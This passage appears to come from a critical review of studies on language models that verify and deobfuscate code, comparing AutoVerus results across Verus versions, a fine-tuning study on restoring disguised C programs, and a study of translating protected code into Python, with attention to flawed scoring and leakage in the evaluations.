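The other system in the comparison, AutoVerus, relies on hand-written instructions for each type of error. Yang and colleagues write that it stayed below 40% on the disguised tasks for every model except GPT-4o, but their own results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 range from 56.5% to 77.3%, depending on the disguise. An update to Verus, which was not intended as a test, exposed AutoVerus's weakness at least as much as the disguises did. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus solved 75.3% of the ordinary tasks under the August 2024 version of Verus and 52.7% under the July 2025 version. The newer version words its error messages differently, so instructions written for the old messages no longer fit. It is also stricter, which accounts for some of the fall.

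### Learning to undo a disguise

Some training aims to teach a model to remove disguises, and then it matters even more which disguises the test contains. Feng and Saha fine-tuned models to turn disguised C programs back into the originals. They disguised 170 programs in four ways and trained each model with and without extra data from a symbolic executor, such as the conditions for each path and sample inputs. These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the three models:

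| Disguise | Behaviour score, untrained | Trained on code only | Trained with extra data | Compiles, untrained (%) | Compiles, trained on code only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted arithmetic | 47.1 | 86.1 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Encoded conditions | 39.9 | 76.8 | 83.6 | 87.9 | 84.8 |
| Flattened control flow | 39.1 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 90.9 | 75.8 |
| Conditions with a fixed outcome | 52.3 | 61.7 | 68.0 | 93.9 | 75.0 |

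Training on code alone raised the behaviour score by 9 to 39 points. For this model, the share of restored code that compiled stayed level or fell, although Feng and Saha write that the training drastically improved it.

A high behaviour score doesn't prove that the restored program behaves like the original, because the score only compares how many test cases the symbolic executor generates for each. A function that returns x + 1 and another that returns x + 2 each need one test case, so the second would count as a perfect restoration of the first.

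This also makes the benefit of the extra data hard to interpret. The researchers produced that data by running the symbolic executor on the undisguised program, so the prompt contained information about the text the model had to recover, including sample inputs from the same tool used for scoring. An analyst with a disguised program doesn't have the original to run. To find out whether symbolic execution helps in practice, the researchers would have to run it on the disguised code.

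The models had practised all four disguises in the test. A model could score well by learning, for example, that `(a * 4 + 4) / 4` should become `a + 1`, without getting any better at understanding strange code. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) gives a reason to suspect this, because it found that even a little knowledge of the common schemes for conditions with a fixed outcome made models significantly better at removing those conditions. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, the fine-tuned model ChatDEOB lost its lead on combined disguises, which is weaker evidence for the same suspicion.

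The data from Feng and Saha would allow a direct test. A model could train on three of the disguises and be tested on the fourth, repeating this until each disguise has been left out of training once. If the gain on the unfamiliar disguise were close to the gain on the practised ones, the model would have learned something general about restoring code. The test should also include undisguised programs, because a model that has learned to rewrite everything may damage code that was fine. The models in the chain-of-thought study mostly left ordinary code alone.

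Restoring a disguised program doesn't necessarily help a model work with it. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate programs into Python. Each model received the plain program, a disguised version, or its own attempt to restore the disguised version. Restoring the code first lowered accuracy for six of the seven. GPT-4.1 solved 92.9% of the tasks from plain code, 90.0% from disguised code and 86.8% after restoring it. CodeLlama-70B fell from 15.2% on disguised code to 3.8% after restoration. The restored programs contained new mistakes, such as a loop that stopped one step early.

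Wen and colleagues also report that restoration let GPT-4.1 solve 69.8% of the tasks it had failed because of the disguise, and made it fail 8.4% of those it had solved despite the disguise. They subtract the second percentage from the first and call the result a strongly positive net effect. But the percentages have different bases, because there were far fewer of these failures than successes. With 10 failures and 90 successes, for example, the model would gain about 7 tasks and lose about 8.

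These models were not specifically trained to remove disguises, and a model that was might do less damage. The tests also used 164 short problems in the style of HumanEval, a public benchmark from 2021. A model that recognises one of these problems can write the Python solution from memory, even if it doesn't understand the disguised code.
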